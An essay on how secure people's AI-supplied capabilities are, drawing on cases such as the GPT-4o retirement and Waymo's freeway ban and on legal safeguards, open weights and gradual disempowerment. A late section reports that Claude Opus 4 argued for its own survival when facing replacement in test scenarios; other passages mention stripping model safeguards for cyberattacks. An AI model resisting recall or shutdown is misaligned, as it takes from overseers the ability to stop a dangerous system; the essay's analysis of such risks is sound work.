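In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. Users could still ask the same app for the same kinds of help, but many protested under the slogan #keep4o. A Forbes headline cited in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) quotes the complaint that "it was very sudden".

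OpenAI then brought GPT-4o back for paying users. In early 2026 it announced that it was retiring the model and would end developers' access in February, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). The protest therefore won paying users about six more months. This served as a long notice period, but nobody had promised it, and users who could not afford a subscription did not get it.

What these users lost depended on what they had used the model for. Someone who wrote business emails with GPT-4o could write them with GPT-5. But *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes people who thought of GPT-4o as a unique individual. One had a companion called Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." For this user, another model with Rui's name and memories would have been someone else. Others said the model had calmed them when they were depressed, or had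 saved them from anxiety.

Nussbaum's list includes being able to form attachments and to grieve for what one has lost. Someone whose friend dies still has that capability if she can form other friendships, however much she misses this one. By the same reasoning, losing Rui did not necessarily take anyone below the threshold, but it could have done so for a person who had nobody else to talk to or whose health depended on those conversations. An assessor would need to know what other support each user had, which can't be learned from public protests.

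*Empathy Is Not What Changed* treats the protest as grief over a broken attachment rather than a judgment that the new models could do less. It concludes that the newer models were not less empathetic. If so, users might in time get similar comfort from them. But the comments from Japanese and English speakers collected in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) include both kinds of complaint. One Japanese user had cried all morning, while an English speaker objected that the new model reasoned badly and contradicted itself.

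All this evidence comes from people who chose to post in public, and the researchers selected which comments to print. It shows that some users suffered, but not how many, or how they were a few months later. It does show that users lost GPT-4o because OpenAI decided to stop offering it. The company was still running ChatGPT and still had the model, which it later brought back.

### Driverless cars and the freeway

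In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had driven into a closed construction area and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody had been hurt. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, as Fortune (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Its cars kept carrying passengers on city streets.

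For most riders this meant a slower journey or a taxi with a human driver. A blind rider loses more if she values travelling without a stranger at the wheel, or if the only practical route to her job is a freeway. But she can still get across town slowly, which is far better than having no ride at all. A few weeks was hardly long enough to provide evidence of how disabled riders in particular managed.

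The case for the ban is strong, because a car that ignores a road closure can kill workers who never agreed to take that risk. But the ban may lead to injuries as well as inconvenience if riders switch to cars driven by people. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. That average covers all kinds of driving, however, and cars with an excellent record elsewhere can still be dangerous around construction sites. It is reasonable to keep the cars off freeways until the company has corrected the fault, but much less reasonable afterwards.

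### Withdrawals that are justified

A person's claim to a secure capability cannot include a right to keep a particular machine running regardless of the harm it does. If it did, a regulator could never stop a dangerous car, and a hospital could never switch off a faulty insulin pump. Nussbaum's thresholds apply to everyone, including road workers endangered by such a car.

A user's informed wish to keep a capability counts for a good deal when only she is at risk, but much less when others are. A blind adult might reasonably keep a reading service that makes occasional mistakes. But the Garante was protecting people whose data OpenAI had collected, whether or not they had ever used ChatGPT, and users could not waive those people's rights for them.

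The withdrawal of GPT-4o is harder to judge. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* cites an article on lawsuits over suicides and the fate of the model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* mentions a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If the same warmth comforted one user and harmed another, their interests conflicted, and the comforted user's testimony could not settle whether the withdrawal was justified. But a possible safety reason for the withdrawal doesn't prove that the company acted on it. An assessor should ask for the evidence of harm, and whether the company could have protected vulnerable users without removing the model for everyone.

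A good reason for restricting a service may not justify the whole restriction. California's ban still allowed city rides, so it removed little more than the dangerous part of the service. Italy's order cut off every user in the country, although most of the conditions the Garante later set concerned notices, forms and age checks. The Garante might have given OpenAI a short deadline for these changes while the service kept running. But the breach had just happened, and the Garante could not yet know how willing OpenAI would be to cooperate.

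Later legal proceedings do not settle whether the block was right. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) held the fine unlawful because the Irish regulator had become the competent authority once OpenAI had a recognised base in Ireland. That ruling concerned jurisdiction and the fine, not the 2023 emergency order.

A justified withdrawal still counts when an assessor estimates how secure a capability is. The blind woman cannot read her post whether her service closed because of greed or because it had started to misread medicine labels. But the reason affects what she can complain of. If the regulator acted properly, nobody wronged her by stopping the service, and nobody dominated her if the regulator had to give reasons and answer to a court. If she has still fallen below the threshold, she has a claim to another means of reading. A government that orders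 the withdrawal is well placed to provide one, since it knows first that people will need it.

### Money, goodwill and the state

| Case | Who withdrew it | Notice | What users had left | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argus II | Second Sight, at first for lack of money | None for Doerr | A device that worked until a part broke | Perk found parts, but others lost their sight for good |
| ChatGPT in Italy | The regulator, through an order that led OpenAI to block users | None | Their own skills, other tools and ways round the block | Access returned after four weeks |
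| GPT-4o | OpenAI, by its own decision | Little in 2025, under two months in 2026 | Newer models | A temporary return for paying users |
| Waymo on freeways | California, then Waymo in other states | A few days at most | City routes and human drivers | Still uncertain in November 2026 |

The clearest permanent losses are those of Argus II users whose implants failed beyond repair. Powell and Zhou write that the end of support left some of them blind again. The loss of GPT-4o is permanent only in the sense that nobody outside OpenAI can reverse it. The company could presumably restore the model whenever it liked, as it did in 2025. GPT-4o's users are therefore still like the subjects of Pettit's generous ruler, who can only hope that he changes his mind.

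Insolvency was the main cause in only one case, and even there it does not explain everything. GPT-4o users and, after 2021, Argus II users were vulnerable to the supplier's own choices. In Italy and California, the state intervened even though the suppliers were solvent and willing to serve. An assessor who checked only a company's accounts and terms of service would not have foreseen either intervention. She also needs to know whether the service breaks the law or endangers anyone, because a supplier that ignores such problems makes its users less secure, even if it is devoted to them.

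Having a large supplier gave users little protection. OpenAI was far richer than Second Sight, but a rich company can retire a product as easily as a poor one, and may do so more readily if the users who object are a small share of its customers.

How well people recovered depended mostly on what they already had or could buy elsewhere. Programmers had their skills, riders had taxis, and Perk had a device he could repair. GPT-4o's most attached users had no such fallback, because they wanted one particular model and one company controlled it. Notice might have helped in all four cases, but it would have helped most where people could prepare. With six months' warning, Argus II users could have bought spare parts and got written advice about MRI scans while there was still someone to ask.

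### What four cases cannot show

These cases cannot show how often withdrawal happens, because they are known only through journalists and economists who found them interesting. Nobody has a reason to write about a service that runs for ten years without trouble, so a list of famous withdrawals can make dependence look more dangerous than it is. The list can also understate the danger by leaving out withdrawals that got no attention. When a small company closes an app used by two hundred disabled people, they may have no journalist to tell and no campaign to join.

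The four cases also cover a narrow range. None involves a brief failure of a cloud provider, though short interruptions are probably the most common kind. None involves a foreign government's sanctions cutting people off, or an AI system itself deciding to stop serving anyone. Except for some Argus II users, nobody had depended on the technology for long. GPT-4o was little more than a year old when OpenAI first replaced it. People who lose an AI system after using it for twenty years may recover much more slowly than the Italian programmers, who lost theirs after four months.

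To estimate the risk, an assessor would need a list of all services of a given kind, including those never withdrawn, with the date each one started and the date and cause of any withdrawal. The list would have to be very long to show that the risk is low. For example, if a single service has run for ten years without a withdrawal, the usual 95% standard rules out only yearly risks above about 26%, because a service with that risk would still have a 5% chance of lasting ten years.

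A 95% lifetime standard limits the yearly risk of withdrawal to 0.064% for a newborn. To show from experience alone that the risk is that low, the assessor would need some 4,700 years of operation without a withdrawal, added up across all the services on her list. ChatGPT is only four years old. If every service had run for four years, she would need about 1,200 independent services.

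## Making an AI-supplied capability secure

We don't yet have enough experience with AI services to know that one is unlikely to end. The blind woman's security therefore depends on what would stop a supplier from withdrawing her service, and on what would let her go on reading if the supplier withdrew it. Wolff (2004), in *Disability Among Equals*, offers a way to sort these safeguards. He holds that three things determine a person's opportunities: her internal resources, which are her own abilities; her external resources, which are her money and the things she controls; and the social and material structure around her, which includes laws, customs, language and the built environment. He compares resources to what she has to play with, and the structure to the rules of the game.

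A government can act on any of the three. It can train or treat the person, which Wolff calls personal enhancement. It can give her more external resources, either cash or something meant for one purpose, such as a computer for a student with learning difficulties. Or it can change the structure, which he calls status enhancement, so that she can do more with what she already has. For the blind woman, these might be braille lessons, money for a human reader, a device that reads without a company's help, and a law that requires the company to keep serving her.

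Wolff takes a similar example from the philosopher Anita Silvers. When Microsoft replaced DOS with Windows, many visually impaired people who relied on screen readers could no longer work until Windows-compatible readers appeared. Their skills and equipment were the same, but the structure around them had changed. Wolff adds that they had been vulnerable all along, perhaps without noticing. A woman who considers only her own skills and equipment can be just as unprepared for such a change.

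Wolff also favours changing the structure because doing so reduces the risk to everyone. If the tax office sent every letter in a format that simple, widely available software could read aloud, a sighted taxpayer who lost his sight next year could still read his letters, and neither he nor the blind woman would have to apply for special help. But Wolff concedes that such changes can be extremely expensive and may achieve little for years. And although the blind woman can buy a backup device right away, one person can rarely change how an institution like the tax office works.

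### A duty to keep serving

The most direct legal safeguard is a duty on the supplier to continue service, as in energy law. The EU's Electricity Directive of 2019 gives households the right to electricity of a specified quality at competitive, non-discriminatory prices, which protects them from companies that would rather not serve them. It also provides for a supplier of last resort, a company that takes over customers whose own supplier has failed. Neither measure prevents power cuts, and households must still pay for their electricity. Small businesses have the right to a supply only where their government extends it to them.

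A similar duty for AI would have to define the service, for instance by requiring that a blind person be able to have any printed letter read to her accurately, in private and within a minute. It should not name a particular model, because that would oblige a company to run outdated software for decades. Some users would have to learn a new service when their supplier changed, whereas a household hardly notices a change of electricity supplier because electricity is the same whoever sells it. The duty would not help the user who believed that their companion, Rui, existed only in GPT-4o.

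Somebody also has to pay for continued service. If the duty to provide it applied to every company from its first day, a small firm might never launch a reading app, because it could not close the app if the app lost money. A government could apply the duty only to large suppliers, or let a supplier leave once another has taken over its users. It could also require suppliers to set aside money for the handover. Suppose that serving each user costs $5 a month and a handover takes six months. A company with a million users would then need to keep $30 million out of its creditors' reach. Without such a fund, the duty would do little for users of a company with no money. Even if the Argus II's users had been owed support in 2020, they might not have received it.

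A contract can create the same duty on a smaller scale, but mainly for customers who can bargain. A hospital that buys thousands of licences might obtain a ten-year guarantee, while a single user has to accept the company's standard terms. A law covers the single user too, but a later parliament can repeal it. It is harder to say whether people could still enforce such rights in an economy that AI systems mostly ran.

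### The right to switch supplier

The EU's Data Act makes it easier for customers to leave providers of data processing services, which include most companies that sell software, computing power or storage over the internet. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the Act gives customers a right to end the contract and move, whatever the contract says, even if they signed it before the rules took effect on 12 September 2025. The provider may not demand more than two months' notice.

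A transitional period follows, during which the provider must help the customer move and take due care to keep the service running, according to Mondaq. This period is normally 30 days, but Deloitte Legal notes that it can last up to seven months in exceptional cases. The customer then has at least 30 more days to retrieve data, according to the Act's text as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. Including the full two months' notice, an ordinary move takes about four months and an exceptional one about ten.

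These rules are designed to help a customer leave a provider that wants to keep her, but the blind woman wants to keep a service that the company may close. The two-month limit caps the notice she must give the company and does not require the company to give her any. If the company closes the service tomorrow, her right to move her data will be of little use, because she needs another service that can read for her.

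She also could not take the model with her. Travers Smith's *The Data Act's changes to cloud services contracts* notes that a customer's exportable data excludes anything protected by the provider's intellectual property or trade secrets. She might keep her saved letters and settings but lose the system that read them. The Act also exempts services that a provider has largely built for one customer and doesn't offer on a broad commercial scale. That could leave out people with unusual disabilities, who are the most likely to need a system built for them and would have the most trouble finding another.

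The rules still help the woman indirectly. A small rival is more likely to survive if customers can switch to it cheaply, and she is safer with several suppliers to choose from. But providers may still charge proportionate penalties for ending a contract early, according to Deloitte Legal. The rules may also change. Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the Data Act proposed by European Commission* (2025) sets out the amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025.

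### Planning for a supplier's failure

EU financial firms must prepare for the case that the Data Act leaves open. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial businesses. It aims to ensure they can withstand and recover from disruptions to their technology, according to EUR-Lex's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*. Where an outside technology company supports a critical or important function, Article 28 requires the firm to have an exit strategy. The strategy must take into account that the supplier might fail or its service might get worse (text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*). The firm must also document and test its plans, and be able to leave the supplier without harming the service its own clients receive.

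DORA puts this duty on the firm that uses the technology. This helps when the supplier is bankrupt, abroad or under a government order, because the bank can still carry out the plan. The bank's customers benefit without having to know which AI model answers their questions.

The duty helps the blind woman only when she deals with her bank, because neither the maker of her reading app nor the hospital that sends her letters is a financial firm. A legislature could extend it to any organisation that uses AI to supply a central capability, including hospitals, schools, tax offices and makers of apps for disabled people. This would be expensive for most of them, since a tested alternative requires a second contract, trained staff and rehearsals. For a charity with three employees, the plan might have to be as simple as an agreement that another charity will take over its users.

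Exit plans can also fail together. Suppose ten hospitals use the same diagnostic system and each plans to move to the same rival, which has room for only two of them. Each plan works in a rehearsal, but eight of the ten fail on the day the system shuts down. No single hospital could notice this problem, so a regulator would have to compare the plans.

### Preserved models

AI companies have begun to make their own promises. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it had publicly released, and of models it used heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists (*Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, 2025). A model's weights are the numbers it acquired in training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Anthropic describes preservation as a low-cost first step that would let it make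 old models available again.

Under the pledge, Anthropic can reverse a loss that could have been permanent, but nobody gains a right to use the model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* states that requests to a retired model fail. The company says it can't keep every model running because the cost grows roughly in line with the number of models it serves. It made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which stayed available to paying subscribers and, on request, to developers after it retired in January 2026. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* doesn't commit to doing the same for every future model.

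Anthropic also promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It gave 60 to 62 days' notice for five of six models it retired between February and August 2026, and 114 days for the sixth. The notice goes to customers using the model. When an app runs on the model, the customer is the company behind the app, so the blind woman would hear of the change only if that company told her.

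The pledge doesn't cover other companies' models, and it lasts only as long as Anthropic does. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the writer thezvi suggests a commitment that others would take over the weights if the company ended before it was safe to release them. That would help more if the new custodian also had the money and permission to run the models. Otherwise users would know a copy existed but couldn't use it.

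### A model of one's own

Someone who has a model's weights doesn't need any such promise. Several developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. If the blind woman has such a model on her own device, no company can switch it off or raise its price, and she keeps it even if the developer goes bankrupt. If her device breaks, she can run a backup copy on another one. Open-weight models are therefore the best prospect for an AI-supplied capability that doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill. But she still needs hardware, upkeep and permission.

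Whether she can run a model at home depends largely on its size. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop or a good phone. A model with a trillion weights takes up 500 gigabytes at the same precision and needs a costly server. The small model may be able to read a letter well but not help her argue with an insurer.

A charity or public library could run a larger model for many people. If the server and staff time cost $100,000 a year and 2,000 people used the system, each would have to pay $50 a year. They would then depend on the charity, but this is much safer than depending on a distant company if blind people elect the charity's board and another charity could download the same weights and take over.

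Upkeep is easy to underestimate because the weights never wear out, but the program that runs them has to work with each new version of the phone's operating system. If nobody updates it, the woman may end up like the people whose screen readers did not work with Windows. Whoever maintains the program is also a supplier, but a volunteer could replace them.

An old model also loses value faster for some purposes than for others. A model that reads print will still be able to read it years later. But if she uses a model to negotiate with an insurer that replaces its own AI system every year, her model could get her worse settlements each time, even while working as well as it did on the day she downloaded it. Downloading a copy therefore secures a capability much better when the capability depends only on the model than when it depends on keeping up with others.

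### Permission to use an open model

Permission to use open-weight models can be a problem because many of the best ones are Chinese. In November 2026, the US House's Homeland Security Committee and its Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on why American companies were adopting these models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). During their seven-month investigation, the committees requested documents from the rental platform Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They found that companies chose the models because they were cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems.

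The two chairmen compare the models to equipment from the Chinese firm Huawei. American carriers kept buying that equipment after a warning in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen think AI models will be harder to remove, because anyone can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. They object to this, but it is also why a user who has downloaded a model can count on keeping it.

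*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes a report that recommends barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. This would not stop the blind woman from using such a model at home. If she worked for a federal contractor, however, she might no longer be allowed to read her work documents with it, even though the model was still on her laptop, and without a replacement she could lose her job. The report also calls for an American open-weight programme, which would make her more secure if it produced a model of similar quality before the ban took effect.

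China might restrict access too. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that the authorities have discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models with companies including Alibaba and ByteDance. The chairmen's report adds that new licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses with state support. Developers could stop publishing new models once the subsidies end, although they can't delete the copies they have already given away.

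American companies may fill part of the gap. *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 25 companies, including Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft, signed a letter in July 2026 defending open weights, and that OpenAI and Google added their names within days. Anthropic had not signed. The letter doesn't oblige anyone to publish a good open model, though, and users who need new versions still depend on the plans of a few large firms.

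### Skills kept in practice

A skill is the only safeguard here that the woman carries with her. Wolff notes that mental and physical abilities are adaptable and serve many purposes. Once she has learned braille, she can use it to read novels, medicine boxes and lift buttons, and nobody can discontinue it. But it helps only with texts that exist in braille, and someone who goes blind at eighty may never learn to read it quickly. Wolff also warns that policies that try to change the person often aim to bring her closer to an idealised norm. A government that answered every complaint about AI services by offering braille lessons would place the whole burden of security on blind people.

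When professionals use a skill on the public's behalf, as doctors do in diagnosis, practising it without AI can harm some people in order to protect others. Suppose a hospital has its doctors work without AI one day in ten to maintain their skills. In the earlier trials of colonoscopy, AI raised the share of patients in whom a doctor found an adenoma by an average of 8 percentage points. If the hospital's AI has the same effect, about eight of every 1,000 patients will go home with a growth that the AI would have helped to find.

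The hospital could avoid most of this by having doctors practise on recorded examinations, where a missed growth harms nobody. But recordings don't train doctors to move the instrument, and doctors may pay less attention to them, so some practice on real patients may still be worthwhile. If so, the hospital should ask for the patients' consent and have a second doctor watch.

### When a system has to be recalled

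All these safeguards make it harder to withdraw an AI system, and making withdrawal impossible would also prevent necessary recalls. A recall may be needed if a reading service begins to misread the doses on medicine labels, or if criminals find that a model is good at breaking into banks.

The conflict is sharpest for open weights. Anyone with enough computing power can use such a model however they like, including for cyberattacks (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). The House chairmen write that a user can strip the safeguards from the Chinese company Zhipu's newest model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. An American developer found that this model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The chairmen also cite public reports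 that an attacker used a tool running on a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, to breach several large South Korean banks. The chairmen want American policy to change, so they have reason to choose alarming examples, but even if these cases are unusual, nobody can recall an open-weight model from attackers without some way to recall it from everybody.

Governments therefore have to decide before a developer publishes the weights. The danger depends on what the model can do, and many of the capabilities on Nussbaum's list don't require a dangerous model. A small model that reads letters and describes rooms is of little use for breaking into a bank, so making it impossible to withdraw poses almost no risk to the public and helps blind people a great deal. People who depend on a model that can build cyberattack tools would be better protected by a duty to continue providing it, an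 exit plan and a fallback, because these leave somebody able to switch the model off.

Small models can have faults too. If the woman's own program turned out to misread doses, its developer could publish a warning and a corrected version, but could not force her to install it. That would matter most if she were a nurse reading labels for her patients.

### Who may withdraw a service, and on what grounds

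For systems that run on a supplier's computers, rules can go a long way towards meeting both needs. A reasonable set would be:

1. Only the supplier or a public authority with a legal power to do so may withdraw the service.
2. They may do so only on grounds that the law lists in advance, such as serious danger to other people.
3. They must give reasons to an independent body, which can see secret evidence and reverse the decision.
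4. They must stop no more of the service than the danger requires.
5. If the withdrawal would take people below the threshold, someone must provide a substitute, before the withdrawal if there is time and very soon afterwards if there isn't.

The first four rules also limit the power that republicans object to, because they make whoever withdraws the service accountable. The fifth lets an authority recall a faulty reading system as long as the blind woman has another way to read that evening.

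Anthropic's promise of 60 days' notice covers only its own decisions to retire a model, so it did not apply when the US government restricted access to two of its models. On a Friday evening in June 2026, the government told the company to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for every customer in order to comply.

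The government acted under a legal power, so the order satisfies the first rule. The government cited national security, but its letter gave no specific details of the concern, according to Anthropic. Anthropic believed the reason was a method of getting round Fable 5's safeguards, and said the method had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. The company called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*). Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and the government may have known something it could not put in a letter. An independent body with access to secret evidence could have judged between them.

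The order also reached well beyond its stated target, since Americans lost access too. Anthropic's other models kept working, so most users presumably had a substitute within minutes and lost a product more than a capability. The government had lifted the restrictions by 30 June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*. If the order had covered the only model that could run some patients' insulin pumps, eighteen days without a substitute could have killed people.

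If a danger is too urgent to wait for a hearing, the authority could stop the service at once but have to justify the decision within, say, three days. After that, the service would resume unless the independent body agreed to extend the stop. The deadline would protect users against an authority that acts first and then delays. However, a dangerous system would sometimes come back too early, because three days is not long to investigate one.

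The AI system could also resist a recall. Anthropic reports that in fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced replacement. It preferred ethical means, but behaved in worrying ways when the scenario ruled them out. A supplier that had promised never to switch off such a model would have given up its freedom to stop a system with its own reasons to resist. Preserving the weights reduces this conflict somewhat, because the supplier can stop a model without destroying it and restore it to users if the concern proves unfounded. Anthropic hopes that such measures will also make its models less inclined to resist retirement, but gives no evidence in its announcement that they do.

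### Combining safeguards

The blind woman would do best to choose safeguards that fail for different reasons. She could use the company's service every day, keep a small open model on her laptop, and be able to get a human reader for important letters, either by paying one or through a good library. She could then use the laptop if the company went bankrupt, and still get a reader if the laptop failed. The table shows how well each safeguard protects against the main threats.

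| Safeguard, and what it changes | Supplier decides to stop | Supplier goes bankrupt | Government orders a stop | Technology breaks or changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to keep serving (structure) | Yes, if she can enforce it | Only with a fund or a successor | No | Partly, if the duty covers repairs and updates |
| Right to switch (structure) | Only if a rival exists | Only if she can still retrieve her data | Only if the order spares a rival | Only if a rival still works |
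| Tested exit plan (structure) | Yes | Yes, unless too many plans rely on one rival | Only if the order spares the alternative | Yes, if the alternative uses different technology |
| Preserved weights (structure) | Only if the company relents | No, unless someone else takes them over | Makes it possible to restore the model later | No |
| Letters in accessible formats (structure) | Yes, for senders who comply | Yes, for senders who comply | Yes, for senders who comply | Mostly |
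| Open-weight model on her own device (external resources) | Yes | Yes | Mostly, though some uses may become illegal | Only with upkeep |
| Money for a human reader (external resources) | Yes, if readers are available | Yes, if readers are available | Yes, if readers are available | Yes, if readers are available |
| Braille kept in practice (internal resources) | Yes, for texts in braille | Yes, for texts in braille | Yes, for texts in braille | Yes, for texts in braille |

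## Judging whole futures

If the blind woman loses her app, she can turn to neighbours who still read print and to a government that does not depend on her supplier. If AI systems supplied most people's health care, education, income and legal help, there might be nobody independent of those systems who could step in. Anyone assessing such a future therefore has to apply the test to everyone at once.

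Suppose that everyone is above the threshold for all ten central capabilities today in each of these futures:

1. The rental future: people get AI services from three or four companies, which may end them as freely as Be My Eyes may end its app.
2. The state-guarantee future: AI systems do nearly all the work, and the law entitles every citizen to an income, medical care and whatever else the thresholds require.
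3. The ownership future: people and communities own capable AI systems and keep the skills to manage without them.
4. The superintelligence future: an AI far more capable than any human at almost everything provides all that people need. It is benevolent, and nobody can overrule it.

The four futures are equally good if judged only by what people can do today. To rank them, the assessor has to know what could take those capabilities away. She also has to decide whether to treat security as part of a capability, as a separate score with its own minimum, or only as a means of keeping the capability.

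### Services rented from a few companies

Competition would give people in the rental future some protection. Suppose three companies each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and any one of them could serve everybody. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same year is one in a million. But the companies might all buy chips from one manufacturer or answer to one government. If a shared cause has a 0.1% chance each year of stopping all three, it accounts for nearly all the risk and has about an 8% chance of happening during an 80-year life.

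The companies would also need customers who can pay. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that people can reliably buy coffee because they have money, which they get mainly by doing useful work. If the rented AI systems take over that work, most people will lose their wages and be unable to pay for the services. The rental future may therefore be only a stage before one in which somebody else pays, most likely the state.

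A legal duty to keep serving users, while it lasts, and tested exit plans could make rented capabilities much more secure. Without these protections, everyone is in the blind woman's position. People who rent everything may also let their skills lapse, which would leave them with no fallback.

### A state that no longer needs its citizens

Citizens in the state-guarantee future can go to court if the payments stop, which looks much safer than relying on a company's terms of service. But Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to think this right could weaken.

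Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways in which people keep economies and governments serving them. People have explicit influence when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also have implicit influence, because no economy, army or civil service has ever been able to run without people. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of American GDP for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues suspect implicit influence matters more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

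A government that depends on taxes from its people's work gains from educating them and keeping them productive. It also needs soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders and who come from the population it might want to mistreat. It needs officials and judges too, and they use their own judgment when they apply its laws. If AI systems generate the taxable profits, police the streets, and draft and apply the laws, the government loses all these reasons to treat people well. It may also be able to predict protests and stop them before they grow. Citizens could keep the same legal rights, but the government would risk much less by ignoring those rights.

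This could happen without anyone planning it. Companies and states would hand task after task to AI because those that refused would fall behind their rivals. A guaranteed income would not solve the problem, and Kulveit and colleagues think it could make it worse. People would lose their economic influence over the state, and the state would gain economic leverage over them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, which is milder, people stay rich, perhaps richer than ever, but have less and less say in what happens. In the absolute case, they struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Even relative disempowerment is a problem by Nussbaum's list of capabilities, which includes control over one's political environment. A wealthy population whose votes no longer decide anything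 has fallen below her threshold for that capability, even if everyone is healthy and well housed.

The closest existing parallel is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and depends less on its citizens' work. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI use before governments lose their incentive to look after people, names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and says most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent oil money on public jobs, subsidies and health care. Their citizens are fairly well provided for but have little power to change the government, which makes these two countries better evidence about the state-guarantee future. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that established rights can survive such wealth, but it still needs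 its workers.

### Whether owners, voters or protesters could prevent it

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson finds the economic part of the argument unconvincing. People who own capital would still earn income from it after wages disappeared, and AI advisers could invest it for them. If AI systems earned their own money, governments could tax more than half of it and give it to people. Davidson also doubts that the leaders of a few states and companies would let themselves lose control if their AI systems did what they wanted and told them the truth. He guesses that all humans losing power despite such AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

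Even if this objection is right, ordinary people could still lose their security. Davidson agrees that states could lose their incentive to serve citizens and that power could pass to a few owners, executives and officials. Thresholds apply to each person, so if a few thousand people stay powerful and everyone else depends on their goodwill, nearly everyone is as insecure as the subjects of Pettit's generous ruler.

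In a comment on Davidson's post, Kulveit replied that property and tax-funded incomes both depend on the state to enforce them, so people would rely on the state even more. Davidson answered that property already depends completely on the state. Another commenter replied that a worker who loses her savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. This reply seems decisive to me, because the ability to earn a living is a fallback, and the state-guarantee future takes it away from everyone.

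Even if money doesn't protect people, their votes might. *How to Count AIs* (2026) responds to the worry about disempowerment by arguing that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and could direct some of the gains to people who lose their jobs. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how citizens could keep those powers but lose control. In its scenario, institutions come to treat human deliberation as slow and costly, so they delegate more to AI. People then lose the ability to judge the decisions, and eventually they can't contest them. This is a conjecture about government around 2049, and there is still little evidence that people lose skills in this way.

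In a comment, Kulveit compared such citizens to the British king. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say over them. Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, and later kings gave way partly because they remembered it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) makes a similar objection to the whole scenario. In Jedlička's view, Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the problem worse, and imagine a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Real societies argue about new technologies, organise against them and sometimes reverse course. He is surely right that people would resist, and a forecast that leaves this out is too confident. But strikes and mass refusal work because someone needs the people taking part. Resistance would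 be most effective early, while employers still need workers and governments still need soldiers, so much depends on how soon people notice the danger.

Governments already support many people whose work they don't need, including pensioners and people with severe disabilities. This is perhaps better evidence for the guarantee than any theory. But these people have working relatives who vote, and most workers expect to grow old themselves, so nobody knows whether support would last if no one worked. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* raises the opposite doubt, that societies may have stopped putting human flourishing first long before AI.

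An assessor should therefore not assume that the guarantee will stay as safe as it is on the first day. Suppose the yearly risk of losing it starts at 0.1% and doubles every twenty years. The chance of keeping it for 80 years is then about 74%, compared with 92% if the risk had stayed the same. To see whether the risk is rising, she could use measures Kulveit and colleagues propose, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and whether people can still understand the laws.

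### Systems that people own

Davidson suggests a way to make people less dependent on yearly payments from the state. The government would use taxes on AI to give everyone a lump sum, and the law would require them to invest it and spend only the returns. Each person given $1 million would have $30,000 a year at a 3% annual return after inflation, without any further decision by parliament. A later government could still seize the money, but it would have to take property from millions of people, which is harder to do unnoticed than trimming a benefit.

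Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that owning capital does not preserve power when technology changes quickly. England's landed aristocrats were powerful at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs. Such a loss matters less for whether people stay above a threshold of capability than for who holds power, because an aristocrat with a shrinking share of national wealth could still afford a doctor. But people on a fixed income would fall below the threshold if AI-run businesses pushed up the price of land and energy until that income no longer covered food and housing.

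In the ownership future, people own the AI systems themselves as well as shares and savings, but they would still need new chips when the old ones wore out. If a village's server lasts ten years and the only chip manufacturer stops selling to it, the village doesn't lose the system suddenly, but has up to ten years to find another source or train people to do the system's work.

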